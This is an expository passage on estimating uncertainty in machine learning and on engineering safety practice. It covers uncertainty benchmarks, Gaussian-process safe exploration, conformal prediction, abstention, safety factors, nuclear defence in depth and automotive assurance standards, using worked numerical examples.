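*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested eighteen methods on the ImageNet photograph collection. For the twelve methods that produced second-order distributions, the researchers calculated the two entropy terms for every image and compared how the terms ranked the images. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.78 and 0.99. (ICLR Blogposts gives the range as 0.8 to 0.999.) The statistical and epistemic estimates were about equally good at detecting unfamiliar images, and also at predicting where human labellers disagreed.

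Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data. Mucsányi and colleagues put this unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between two estimators, an ordinary network's class probabilities and the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image lies from the training images in the network's internal representation. Separate estimates therefore seem possible, even though the entropy formula didn't provide them.

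A newer study casts doubt on the correlation test. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) define epistemic uncertainty as *regret*, the amount by which a network's expected loss on an image exceeds that of the best possible predictor. Measuring regret requires the true probability of each label, so they used datasets in which several people had labelled every image. One, CIFAR-10H, has about fifty labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. On this dataset, the true statistical and epistemic uncertainties had a correlation of 0.87, because the networks mostly erred on images that people also found ambiguous. Accurate estimates of the two uncertainties can therefore be highly correlated.

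This doesn't show that the current methods work well. On two other datasets, the images with the highest total error clearly differed from those with the highest regret, so two separate estimates could have helped. But combining both estimates brought the median of fourteen methods only 4% and 9% closer to the optimum than using the better one alone. Both studies treat disagreement among labellers as the true statistical uncertainty. That works for ambiguous photographs, but we can learn little from it about sensor noise.

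Paplhám and colleagues also checked whether the usual tests identify the methods that estimate regret well. On CIFAR-10H, the correlation between methods' ranking at estimating regret and their ranking at detecting unfamiliar images was only 0.18 when those images resembled the training data and 0.04 when they were very different. Repeating the regret test with other random starting weights gave almost the same ranking (0.93), so training noise doesn't explain the low correlations. The correlations were higher on a dataset of faces, at 0.64 and 0.47. A method chosen because it detects unfamiliar images well may still be poor at showing where the network is wrong.

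### Errors that every network shares

Jiménez and colleagues used artificial data to examine what the estimates leave out. They generated points from

$$y = \sin\!\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right) + \epsilon,$$

with Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is $x^2$. Towards the left, where $x$ is small, the curve oscillates quickly and there is almost no noise. Towards the right, the curve is smooth and the noise is large. An ideal method would report high epistemic uncertainty on the left and high statistical uncertainty on the right.

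A deep ensemble of ten networks did badly on the left. Training discourages networks from fitting fast oscillations, so all ten missed them in a similar way. Because they agreed, the epistemic estimate was low. The error appeared in the statistical estimate instead. If $f$ is the true curve, $\hat f$ the network's prediction and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise, the average squared error that the network sees at a given input is

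$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f)^2\big] = \sigma^2 + (f-\hat f)^2,$$

and training fits the predicted variance to the whole sum. At $x$ = 0.1 the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. A network that misses the curve there by 0.5 will learn a standard deviation of about 0.5 and attribute it to noise. An engineer who trusts the label would conclude that more data can't help, when more data or a better model would remove nearly all of the error.

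The ensemble also missed part of the variation between networks. Its members share one training set, so their disagreement reflects only the randomness in training. To measure the effect of the data as well, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 separate datasets and trained ten networks on each. These 200 networks varied more than the ensemble suggested, and all the other methods they tested also underestimated epistemic uncertainty. Resampling the data for each ensemble member improved the estimate, but it was still too low.

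They recommend treating an estimate of epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound in safety-critical uses. A high value is a good reason to be careful, but a low value doesn't show that the network is right and wouldn't justify relaxing a worst-case assumption.

Other researchers are more optimistic about replacing the single second-order distribution with a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions like those in Walley's theory. In *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) report that four models built on sets or intervals detected unfamiliar images better than Bayesian networks and ensembles after training on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The four models were also more accurate and better calibrated. This is probably the strongest recent evidence for such methods, but it comes from advocates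 of the approach, who acknowledge that choosing among the models and scaling them up are still open problems. The evidence also relies partly on the detection test, which hardly agreed with the test of regret on CIFAR-10H.

### Error bars that depend on distance

A *Gaussian process* doesn't use a network's weights at all. It treats the values of an unknown function at any set of inputs as jointly normal, and a formula called the *kernel*, $k(x,x')$, sets how closely the values at $x$ and $x'$ are related. Suppose that an engineer is tuning a brake controller. Each setting $x$ has an unknown score $f(x)$, and she has measured the score at $t$ settings, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The predictive variance at a new setting is

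$$\sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_t(x)^{\top}\big(K_t+\sigma^2 I\big)^{-1}k_t(x),$$

where $K_t$ holds the kernel values between the measured settings and $k_t(x)$ those between the measured settings and the new one. The first term is the uncertainty before any measurement, and the second is the reduction due to the data.

The measured scores don't appear in the formula. For a given kernel and noise level, the variance depends only on where the engineer measured, so a surprising score leaves the error bars exactly as wide as an expected one. (Many programs also adjust the kernel to fit the scores, which gives the scores an indirect influence.)

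With one measurement at $x_1$ and the common squared-exponential kernel, the formula becomes

$$\sigma_1^2(x) = 1 - \frac{e^{-(x-x_1)^2/\ell^2}}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

The *length scale* $\ell$ is the distance one can move before the function changes much. The table gives the standard deviation at a distance of 0.5 from the measurement, for a noise variance of 0.01.

| Length scale | Standard deviation |
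|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.26 |

The same measurement either barely reduces the engineer's uncertainty or cuts the standard deviation by about three quarters, depending on a number she chose. The uncertainty estimate does increase with distance from the data, which ensembles don't guarantee, but it is correct only if the function is as smooth as the kernel implies.

### The bound that safe exploration has to assume

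Some settings of a brake controller are dangerous even to try. SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, starts from settings that the engineer knows to be safe. After each trial it updates a Gaussian process and calculates a lower limit for the score at every other setting. It tries a new setting only if the limits show that the score there is above a safety threshold $h$. The algorithm is safe if its limits hold for all settings and all trials at once:

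$$P\big(|f(x)-\mu_t(x)| \le \beta_t\,\sigma_t(x)\ \text{ for all } x \text{ and } t\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $\mu_t$ is the predicted score.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give a multiplier that makes this true:

$$\beta_t = \|f\|_k + R\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\lambda}\Big(\ln\det\big(I+K_t/\lambda\big)+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)}.$$

$R$ limits the strength of the noise, and $\lambda$ is the noise variance that the engineer enters into the Gaussian process. The second term covers the noise, and $\delta$ appears only there. The first term, $\|f\|_k$, is the *norm* of the unknown function, a measure of its complexity. For a function built from copies of the kernel, $f = \sum_n \alpha_n k(\cdot,x_n)$, its square is

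$$\|f\|_k^2 = \sum_n\sum_m \alpha_n\alpha_m k(x_n,x_m).$$

Functions with large, rapid changes have a large norm.

Even perfect measurements would not remove the first term, because the score could dip sharply and recover between two measured settings. Without noise, the dip can take the score as far as $\|f\|_k\,\sigma_t(x)$ from the prediction. At a standard deviation of 0.48, this is 4.8 units for a norm of 10 and 1.2 units for a norm of 2.5. A program can calculate the norm of the smoothest function that passes through the data, but this is only a lower bound on the true function's norm, because the true function may vary more between measurements.

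The guarantee combines a probability for the noise with a worst-case assumption about the function. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) notes that an adversary could choose any function whose norm is within the bound. $\delta$ doesn't include the chance that the engineer got the bound wrong.

Fiedler and colleagues showed how much this matters by running SafeOpt 10,000 times, with $\delta$ set to 0.01, on an artificial function with a norm of 10. Many published versions fix $\beta$ at 2, 3 or 4 instead of using the formula, because the guaranteed limits tend to be too wide to allow exploration.

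| How the experimenters set $\beta$ | Runs with an unsafe trial |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| By the formula, with the true norm of 10 | 0 |
| By the formula, with a norm of 2.5 | 1,338 |

With a $\delta$ of 0.01, up to 100 unsafe runs would have been acceptable. The formula easily met that requirement with the true norm, but with the wrong one there were 13 times as many unsafe runs as acceptable. Choosing an enormous norm to be safe doesn't work either, because the limits become so wide that the algorithm can't leave its starting settings. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), nobody can currently derive a bound on the norm from ordinary engineering knowledge.

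Fiedler and colleagues replace the norm with two quantities that engineers find easier to interpret. One is the steepest slope $L$ that the function can have, and the other is the largest possible measurement error $E$. If a trial at $x_t$ gave the score $y_t$, the true score there was at least $y_t - E$, and at a distance $d$ it can be lower by at most $L\,d$. A new setting is therefore safe if

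$$y_t - E - L\,d \ge h.$$

With a score of 5, an error limit of 0.5, a slope limit of 2 and a threshold of 3, every setting within a distance of 0.75 is safe. This guarantee doesn't involve probability. The Gaussian process only helps choose which safe setting to try next, so a bad kernel can waste trials but can't cause an unsafe one. The slope limit is still an assumption, and an engineer can't estimate it by trying settings because the trials have to be safe. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) says that finding such a limit is not trivial, though it reports that researchers have used the method to tune a car's steering controller.

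There has also been progress on the norm, which the algorithm of Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, estimates from data with a statistical guarantee. The algorithm tuned control policies safely in simulators and on a real inverted pendulum, a standard test in which a machine balances a rod. *PACSBO* (2024) takes a similar approach but still assumes that the unknown function has the kind of smoothness the kernel describes. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, found that some mistakes in the model weaken the limits only gradually. But *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that no policy can be certified as safe without assumptions about the structure of the unknown system.

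### Intervals with guaranteed coverage

*Conformal prediction* puts an interval around each prediction and guarantees how often the interval contains the truth, however bad the underlying network is. It does not explain where the uncertainty comes from. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for a network $h$ that estimates distances.

1. Train the network on one part of the data and keep $n$ other examples for calibration.
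2. For each calibration example, calculate the error $s_i = |y_i - h(x_i)|$.
3. Choose a violation probability $\delta$, and let $q$ be the $k$-th smallest error, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\delta)$ rounded up.
4. For a new image $x$, output the interval from $h(x)-q$ to $h(x)+q$.

With 999 calibration examples and a $\delta$ of 0.1, $q$ is the 900th smallest error. For the distance-measuring car, $q$ would be about 0.82 metres.

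The guarantee requires the data to be *exchangeable*, which means that every order of the calibration examples and the new one is equally probable. Independent draws from one fixed distribution meet this condition. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places when we sort all the errors by size. The chance that it is among the $k$ smallest is therefore at least $k/(n+1)$, and so

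$$P\big(|y-h(x)| \le q\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

This argument doesn't assume a Gaussian or any other distribution shape, so it avoids the problem with Gaussian tails, but it still needs enough data. If $\delta$ is smaller than $1/(n+1)$, then $k$ is larger than $n$ and the interval has to be infinitely wide. A violation probability of one in a billion therefore takes about a billion calibration examples. The probability is also an average over possible sets of calibration examples. With 999 examples, the actual coverage of a 90% interval will usually be between 88% and 92%.

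If the camera bracket sags after calibration, the errors no longer come from the same distribution as before. The distance estimates for a van 30 metres away shift by 2.7 metres, so what the software still labels a 90% interval, 0.82 metres on either side of the estimate, contains the true distance in fewer than one frame in 10,000.

Even without any shift, the guarantee is only an average over all images. If 1% of frames are foggy, the intervals can miss the truth in every foggy frame and still have 90% coverage overall, as long as they cover 90.9% of the clear frames. Developers can reduce the problem by dividing each error by the network's predicted standard deviation, which widens the interval for images where that prediction is larger. The guarantee is still an average, though, and the adjustment helps only to the extent that the predicted standard deviation tracks the actual errors.

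A stronger remedy is to calibrate foggy and clear frames separately, which guarantees 90% coverage in each group. This requires at least nine foggy examples. With nine, $k$ is 9 and the interval extends to the largest error, but the interval would be infinitely wide with only eight. Like the separate failure rates that Herd and colleagues calculated, this method protects only groups that someone has thought of and can recognise on the road.

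Jiménez and colleagues regard conformal prediction as a complement to epistemic estimates, because a wide interval doesn't show whether more data would narrow it. That may not matter for a safety margin, because the engineer needs to know how large the error can be. The interval gives a defensible bound on the error at moderate probabilities if conditions stay the same.

### When the software should refuse to answer

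A system can use an uncertainty estimate to *abstain*, or give no answer, when the estimate exceeds a threshold. Abstaining helps a moving car only if a fallback system can take over.

The right estimate to use depends on what happens next. Suppose a network's expected loss on a foggy image is 0.30, of which 0.28 is noise that no predictor could avoid, and its expected loss on a picture of an odd object is 0.20, of which 0.15 is regret. If the aim is to make as few errors as possible on the images that the network does answer, it should abstain on the foggy one. If a human will answer instead, and sees no more through the fog than the network does, the odd object is the better one to hand over. Paplhám and colleagues proved that when developers limit both the average loss and the average regret, the best rule is to abstain whenever

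$$(1-\lambda)\,A(x) + \lambda\,E(x) > \tau,$$

where $A$ is the true statistical part, $E$ is the true regret and $\lambda$ lies between one half and one. At one half the rule uses total uncertainty, and at one it uses regret alone.

For the first aim, sophisticated uncertainty estimates may add little. In ImageNet tests by Mucsányi and colleagues, most methods were about as good as an ordinary network's own probabilities at giving wrong answers a higher uncertainty than right ones. Evidential networks did considerably better, although the size of their estimates has a weak theoretical basis.

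Abstention does not prevent errors that come with low estimated uncertainty. If every member of an ensemble mistakes a refrigerator for flat road, their agreement keeps the estimated uncertainty low and the software does not abstain.

Another approach is to check whether the input is unfamiliar, whatever the network's answer. Researchers call this *out-of-distribution detection*. If $p_{\text{id}}$ is the distribution of familiar images and $p_{\text{ood}}$ that of unfamiliar ones, the best possible score is the ratio

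$$\frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)}.$$

No other score catches more unfamiliar images than this ratio at the same rate of false alarms, but the ratio depends on what the unfamiliar images look like. A developer can collect pictures of some unfamiliar objects, such as refrigerators, but can't collect pictures of objects that nobody has thought of.

Mucsányi and colleagues tested how well different methods detect unfamiliar images, using copies of ImageNet pictures corrupted enough to reduce the network's accuracy by 27%. The usual measure is the probability that an unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a familiar one, so guessing would achieve 0.5. The worst method reached 0.675. The Mahalanobis method did best, but it was the only one whose developers had tuned it on pictures with this level of corruption, and its advantage disappeared at the next level up.

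Detection is harder still when the event is rare. Suppose one frame in a million shows a refrigerator, and a detector catches 95% of these frames but wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. It then raises more than 10,000 false alarms for every refrigerator it catches, or about one every ten seconds of driving at ten frames per second. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more refrigerators.

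An unfamiliar input is also not necessarily dangerous. A van in a colour absent from the training data might trigger an alarm even though the network measures its distance accurately. Conversely, a network can be badly wrong about an image that looks ordinary.

According to ICLR Blogposts, some recent systems first check whether the input is too far from the training data, then whether the classifier is too uncertain. They abstain if either is true. Both checks could miss the effect of the sagging bracket. It shifts the image by only ten pixels, which a bump in the road can also do, and a network that has learned to rely on the camera's usual angle may give the wrong distance with its usual small variance.

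## How do safety engineers guard against what they cannot put a distribution on?

A sagging camera bracket can cause a network to measure distances wrongly without the software that checks it detecting the error. The car's builders may be able to keep it safe by leaving more room to stop than they calculated it needs, or by fixing the camera directly to the windscreen frame so that there is no bracket to sag. Neither measure requires a probability. The extra room also helps against causes that nobody has thought of, as long as the distance errors they produce are small enough.

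### Four strategies, in hardware and in software

The surest way to deal with a hazard is to remove it, which Möller and Hansson call *inherently safe design*. For example, filling an airship with helium instead of hydrogen means the gas can't catch fire even if the equipment that keeps sparks away from it fails. Varshney and Alemzadeh say developers can do something similar in machine learning by insisting on models that people can read and by leaving out inputs that don't cause the outcome. Their example is a model that predicts which IBM employees will resign within six months. Because its rules were readable, the team noticed that some of them relied on contract terms that tied the staff of an acquired company to IBM for a fixed period. That pattern fitted the past data but would not have continued. Varshney and Alemzadeh don't accept an explanation added to an opaque model afterwards,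 because the explanation isn't the rule that makes the predictions. They knew of no self-driving car that used readable models.

*Safety reserves* are spare capacity. A bridge that can carry twice its greatest expected load has a safety factor of two, while the minimum distance between aircraft is a safety margin, which engineers add instead of multiplying. For a network $h$, let $\theta$ stand for whatever is unknown about the conditions of use and $R(h,\theta)$ for the expected loss in those conditions. $R^*(\theta)$ is the loss that the best network would have if its developers knew $\theta$. Developers can then choose $h$ to keep one of these quantities small:

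$$\max_\theta \frac{R(h,\theta)}{R^*(\theta)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_\theta \big(R(h,\theta)-R^*(\theta)\big).$$

Suppose three networks have the following losses.

| Network | Clear weather | Fog | Largest ratio | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, best in clear weather | 1 | 10 | 1.67 | 4 |
| B, a compromise | 2 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| C, best in fog | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

If 1% of frames are foggy, A has the lowest average loss, 1.09. Measuring the shortfall as a ratio also favours A, but measuring it as a difference favours B. Developers who don't assign a probability to fog must still choose how to measure the shortfall. They must also list the possible values of $\theta$, so this kind of reserve covers fog only if someone thought to include it.

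A train with a dead man's handle stops when its driver falls asleep, which is an example of *safe failure*. A machine learning classifier usually fails safely by abstaining when a case lies close to the boundary between two classes. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that distance from the boundary means little where there were no training examples, because inductive bias alone places the boundary there. They recommend sending every rare combination of features to a person, however confident the model is. In IBM's data, for instance, such a case might be a single employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion. When a decision must be made within milliseconds, no person can step in, and the only option is to stop the operation in a reasonable way.

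*Procedural safeguards* are measures outside the core of the system, such as audits, training and posted warnings. For learned systems, Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest software that warns inexperienced users when they set up training data badly. They also want developers to publish their data, because outsiders can't judge a learned system from its source code alone.

The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) divides safety measures slightly differently, into inherent, passive, active and procedural. A wall around a chemical tank is passive because it holds back a leak whatever the cause, while an automatic valve is active because it works only if a sensor detects the leak. A model that declines to answer is also an active safeguard, since software first has to detect that something is wrong.

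### Why a safety factor covers causes that nobody listed

In the 1860s, the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a safety factor of two for parts under tension. According to Hansson, standard accounts give five reasons for such factors: loads may be higher than expected, materials may be worse than expected, the theory of how a part fails may be imperfect, some failure mechanisms may be unknown, and people make mistakes.

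Engineers can describe variation in loads and materials with distributions, but the tails of those distributions are hard to determine. Hansson mentions that test data often can't distinguish a gamma distribution from a lognormal one. If a part has an average strength of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the chance that its strength is below 80 is 1.7% under the gamma distribution and 1.4% under the lognormal. The chance that it is below 50 is about one in three billion under the gamma and one in 380 billion under the lognormal.

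For the other three reasons there is usually no distribution. A safety factor can still cover them, because a part breaks only when the total load exceeds its remaining strength, whatever reduced it. Suppose a steel rod has a safety factor of two, but the load is 20% higher than expected, the steel is 10% weaker, and the theory overstated the rod's strength by 15%. The rod has to carry 1.2 times the expected load and can carry 2 × 0.9 × 0.85 = 1.53 times the expected load. An unforeseen crack could remove a fifth of its remaining strength without breaking it.

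NASA takes a stricter view of the factor of 1.5 that it applies to external loads. Its engineers may not rely on this factor to cover modelling errors, bad design or variation in materials, which they have to control in other ways. The apparent conflict with Hansson's list is mostly about how engineers account for the margin. Extra metal resists an overload whatever its cause, but an engineer who uses it to justify both a rough model and a heavier payload is counting the same margin twice.

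A safety factor also helps only with causes that act through the quantity the engineer increased. Leancrew's *Factors of safety* (2025), a blog post by an engineer, calls the Tacoma Narrows bridge collapse perhaps the most famous one from a previously unknown mode of failure. The bridge's designers had allowed for steady pressure from strong winds. In November 1940 a wind of only about 40 miles an hour set the deck twisting, and the movement grew until the bridge broke up.

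The price of a safety factor can rise faster than the factor itself, because a structure has to carry its own weight. Suppose that each kilogram of load-bearing capacity requires $k$ kilograms of structure. With a payload $P$ and a safety factor $F$, the weight $W$ of the structure satisfies

$$W = kF\,(P+W), \quad\text{so}\quad W = \frac{kF}{1-kF}\,P.$$

If $k$ is 0.2, a safety factor of 1.5 requires 0.43 kilograms of structure per kilogram of payload, a factor of two requires 0.67 and a factor of three requires 1.5. With a factor of five, the structure can't carry any payload. An aircraft designer therefore has good reason to use a smaller factor and make up the difference with careful analysis and testing.

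Building codes also contain less visible reserves because their simplified formulas err on the safe side. TUM's *Structural design code of the 21th century*, a research project in Munich, aims to reveal this "hidden safety" and find the best trade-off between material and safety. Some of the material may well be unnecessary, but Leancrew warns that a long run of success can lead people to think past designs were too conservative and to reduce the safety factor. A record without collapses doesn't show whether the reserve was never needed or was covering something nobody knew about.

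### Nuclear plants use probabilities and barriers

Nuclear engineers calculate the risks they can in a *probabilistic risk assessment*. They list events that could start an accident and multiply the frequency of each by the probabilities of the failures that would have to follow. If a plant loses outside power once in 20 years and its emergency generators then all fail one time in a thousand, it will be without power about once in 20,000 years. This calculation accounts for random failures. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) divides the remaining uncertainty, which is epistemic, into uncertainty about parameters, models and completeness.

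Engineers express uncertainty about a parameter as a range. For example, they might estimate a failure rate at one in 100,000 per year, with a 90% range that extends a factor of ten in each direction. If the rate follows a lognormal distribution, its mean is 2.7 times its median, because the high values contribute most to the mean. The NRC compares means with its risk guidelines, so more uncertainty about a rate raises the plant's estimated risk even if the median stays the same.

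When experts disagree about the right model, they often use a *logic tree*. Each branch is a possible model with a weight, and the weights add up to one. Suppose that three models of earthquake shaking put the annual frequency of damage to the cooling system at one in a million, one in 100,000 and one in 10,000. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is

$$0.5\times10^{-6}+0.3\times10^{-5}+0.2\times10^{-4} = 2.35\times10^{-5}.$$

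The most pessimistic model accounts for 85% of this average. Moving a weight of 0.1 from that model to the most optimistic model would cut the average by 42%.

Ellis Krinitzsky, an American engineering geologist, objected in the 1990s that such weights are themselves opinions. No experiment shows that a model deserves 0.2 instead of 0.1, and averaging the answers can hide the disagreement between models. The correct model may also be missing from the tree. Defenders can reply that an engineer who picks a single model gives it a weight of one, which is also an opinion and usually a worse one. A good compromise is to report each branch's result alongside the average, so whoever sets the requirement can see what depends on the weights.

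The third kind of uncertainty concerns what the assessment leaves out, and nuclear engineers deal with it through *defence in depth*, which means using several independent layers of protection. In Sweden's plan for nuclear waste, as Hansson describes it, a copper canister holds the waste, bentonite clay surrounds the canister, and both lie deep in rock chosen to slow any leak. By the usual standards of risk assessment, so many barriers are unnecessary. They make sense because the canister might fail for a reason that the calculation doesn't include.

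This policy also limits how far a plant owner can use a calculation to justify relaxing a requirement. The NRC considers an increase in core damage frequency very small if it is less than one in a million per year. Even then, the change must preserve defence in depth and sufficient safety margins.

Hansson defends extra safety barriers with the example of an imaginary ship. According to a risk assessment, the ship is practically unsinkable, and lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per expected life saved. He thinks a good engineer should install them anyway, because the assessment may be wrong. Suppose the lifeboats cost two million dollars and would save 2,000 people if the ship sank, and the calculated probability of sinking is one in a million. They then cost a billion dollars per expected life saved. If there is a 1% chance that the assessment is wrong, and the ship has a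 1% chance of sinking if it is, the cost falls to about ten million. A Bayesian can therefore argue for lifeboats too, but only by using two probabilities that nobody has measured. Hansson doubts that engineers can accurately adjust a calculation for its own possible errors.

Barriers help less if one cause can defeat several of them. At the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power, and the tsunami it caused disabled nearly all the emergency generators.

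Doorn and Hansson, in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, regard probabilistic assessment and safety factors as complementary. They find probabilistic assessment particularly useful for setting priorities and judging how much a safety measure achieves. *Reliability based structural design* similarly observes that engineers in practice still use other safety concepts, such as robustness design, even though a Bayesian analysis should in principle cover every uncertainty about a structure.

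### Looking for hazards in systems that work as designed

A car can be dangerous without a broken part or a programming mistake. A network that mistakes a refrigerator for flat road may be running exactly as trained. ISO 26262, the main standard for malfunctions in a road vehicle's electronics, doesn't address this case well, and a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards caused by limits of the intended function. A *triggering condition* is a circumstance that exposes such a limit. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) describes how developers try to find as many dangerous triggering conditions as possible and make the car safe in them, so that few unknown ones remain.

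Engineers can sometimes estimate how much is still unknown. The statistician I. J. Good published a suitable formula in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. If a test fleet has recorded $N$ dangerous encounters, of which $N_1$ are of a kind that occurred only once, then

$$P(\text{the next encounter is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}.$$

If a fleet has recorded 1,000 encounters, and 50 of them were of kinds seen only once, about 5% of future encounters will be of kinds not seen before. This gives engineers a probability for the unmodelled causes as a group, even though nobody can name any of them. The estimate holds only while the fleet keeps driving in similar conditions, and it doesn't measure how much harm a new kind of encounter would do.

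ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles that ISO published in December 2024, builds on ISO 21448. Developers who follow this approach still have to convince others that the remaining risk is acceptable, which is the purpose of an assurance case. Burton and Herd express its main claim as a contract. Let $A(i)$ mean that input $i$ satisfies the stated assumptions, and $G(i, M(i))$ that the output of model $M$ meets the guarantee, such as locating a hazardous object to within 20 centimetres. A perfect model would satisfy

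$$A(i) \Rightarrow G\big(i, M(i)\big) \quad \text{for every input } i.$$

Since real models make errors, the developer claims only that the guarantee holds with an acceptably high probability when the assumptions do.

That probability depends on how often each kind of input occurs on the road, but a simple test average weights every sample equally. Suppose a network fails on 10% of foggy pictures and 0.1% of clear ones. If 1% of the test pictures are foggy, the measured failure rate is 0.2%. In a region where 10% of driving is in fog, the actual rate is 1.1%, more than five times as high. Burton and Herd call such a difference between estimated and actual failure rates an *assurance gap*.

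Burton and Herd use a scale by the economist Sheila Dow to judge how well engineers can close such gaps. The first two levels concern randomness and the precision of a measured probability, which statistics can handle. The third concerns whether the evidence is complete. The fourth concerns whether anyone understands the structure of the system at all, and there engineers can rely only on qualitative judgement. Researchers have tried to calculate confidence in a whole assurance case, for instance with Bayesian inference, but Burton and Herd note that the inputs are again partly judgement, so the objection to logic trees applies here too.

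One example is a network that has to recognise pedestrians. Nobody can write down everything a pedestrian might look like, so it is hard to support a claim that the training data cover all pedestrians. One remedy is to require the network to detect every obstacle, human or not, so that a gap in the definition of "pedestrian" matters less. A detector for unfamiliar inputs is a weaker remedy, partly because engineers may not be able to show that unfamiliarity caused a given error.

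In a talk on the same work, Burton (2023) concluded that some gap will remain for any non-trivial system. Developers have to compensate with conservative assurance methods or protection elsewhere in the system.

Two engineers at Bosch, Gansch and Adee (2020), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, sort the available measures into four groups.

- *Prevention* avoids uncertainty, for example with simple designs or a restricted area of use.
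- *Removal* reduces it, through safety analysis before release and observation of cars in the field afterwards.
- *Tolerance* lets the system cope with it, for example through sensors with overlapping fields of view.
- *Forecasting* estimates how much is left, so that the company can decide whether to release the product.

Gansch and Adee put prevention first because it makes further measures unnecessary. They expect little from tolerance against unmodelled causes, since developers can build in only what they know. Field observation works better because it can reveal causes missing from the model. They give the example of an astronomer whose model has two planets and who sees them move in a way that only a third could explain. Making the two-planet model more precise would not have revealed the third planet. With cars, however, the observation that reveals a missing cause may be an accident.

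A detector that flags novel objects would give earlier warning, but engineers cannot rely on one completely. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that a network learns only the features it needs for its training task. If novel objects differ from familiar ones in some other respect, the network may represent both in the same way, and the detector will miss the novel ones. The report concludes that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, and it recommends continuously collecting new cases and retraining.

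### Worst-case limits around probabilistic parts

Designers can also combine the two kinds of guarantee in one machine. The simplest way is to restrict the *operational design domain*, meaning the conditions in which the machine may run. A driver-assistance system might operate only on motorways, in daylight and good weather. It then doesn't need to handle an icy hill, but it must detect when it has left its domain. Satellite positioning can confirm that the car is on a motorway, but a camera has to detect fog. If the detector misses the fog on 5% of foggy trips and 1% of trips are foggy, the system will drive in fog on one trip in 2,000.

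Another method is to add a fallback simple enough for engineers to verify. The computer scientist Lui Sha developed this idea under the name *Simplex*. A complicated controller runs the machine, and a simple one takes over before the machine leaves the region from which the simple one can recover. In a car, the complicated controller may set any speed that lets the fallback stop within the free road ahead. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 39 metres to stop, with a delay of half a second and braking at 7 metres per second squared. Nobody has to understand the complicated controller for this to work, but the measurement of the free road must be right. If that measurement comes from the camera with the sagging bracket, both controllers receive the same wrong distance.

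The National Academies recommend acting early when sensor readings are uncertain. Suppose the same car detects an object 100 metres ahead that it can't identify. If it brakes gently for two seconds, at 3 metres per second squared, it will be travelling at 14 metres per second and be 66 metres from the object. It will then need 21 metres to stop, which leaves 45 metres in which to keep trying to identify the object.

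A *behavioural contract* limits what a machine has to expect from others. Researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving systems, proposed one in 2017 called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It requires a car to keep enough distance to avoid hitting the car in front, provided that car brakes no harder than an agreed limit. If both travel at speed $v$, the minimum distance is

$$d = v\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v+a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v^2}{2B}.$$

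Here $\rho$ is the rear car's reaction time, $a$ the most it may accelerate during that time, $b$ the least it will brake afterwards and $B$ the hardest the front car will brake. With both cars travelling at 30 metres per second, $\rho$ = 0.5 seconds, and $a$ = 2, $b$ = 4 and $B$ = 8 metres per second squared, the distance is 79 metres, which covers the worst case the contract allows. If the front car hit a fallen tree and stopped almost at once, the rear car would need 135 metres.

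Drivers follow common rules, but a person walking around a room can turn at any moment. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) combines a worst-case bound with a probabilistic one for a small drone flying near such a person. The worst-case bound covers the drone and comes from an earlier method, FaSTrack, which calculates how far wind and other disturbances within stated limits can push the drone off its planned path. The planner then treats the drone as if it filled a box of that size.

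The probabilistic part covers the person. The model assumes that she tends to choose actions $u$ with a high value $Q(x,u)$ from her position $x$, where the value is higher the shorter her remaining walk to a known goal:

$$P(u \mid x) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(x,u')}}.$$

With a large $\beta$ she almost always takes the shortest path, and with $\beta = 0$ every action is equally likely. Economists and psychologists usually take $\beta$ to measure how rational a person is. Fisac and colleagues use it to measure how well the model fits, and update it as they watch her walk.

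Suppose she can go straight or take a detour that is a metre longer. With $\beta$ = 10, the probability that she takes the detour is one in 22,000, and with $\beta$ = 0.05 it is 49%. If the software starts with a probability of 99% on 10 and 1% on 0.05, and she takes the detour, Bayes' rule raises the probability of 0.05 to 99%. The software's predictions immediately spread out and the drone gives her more room, even if the software has no data about the spilled coffee she was avoiding.

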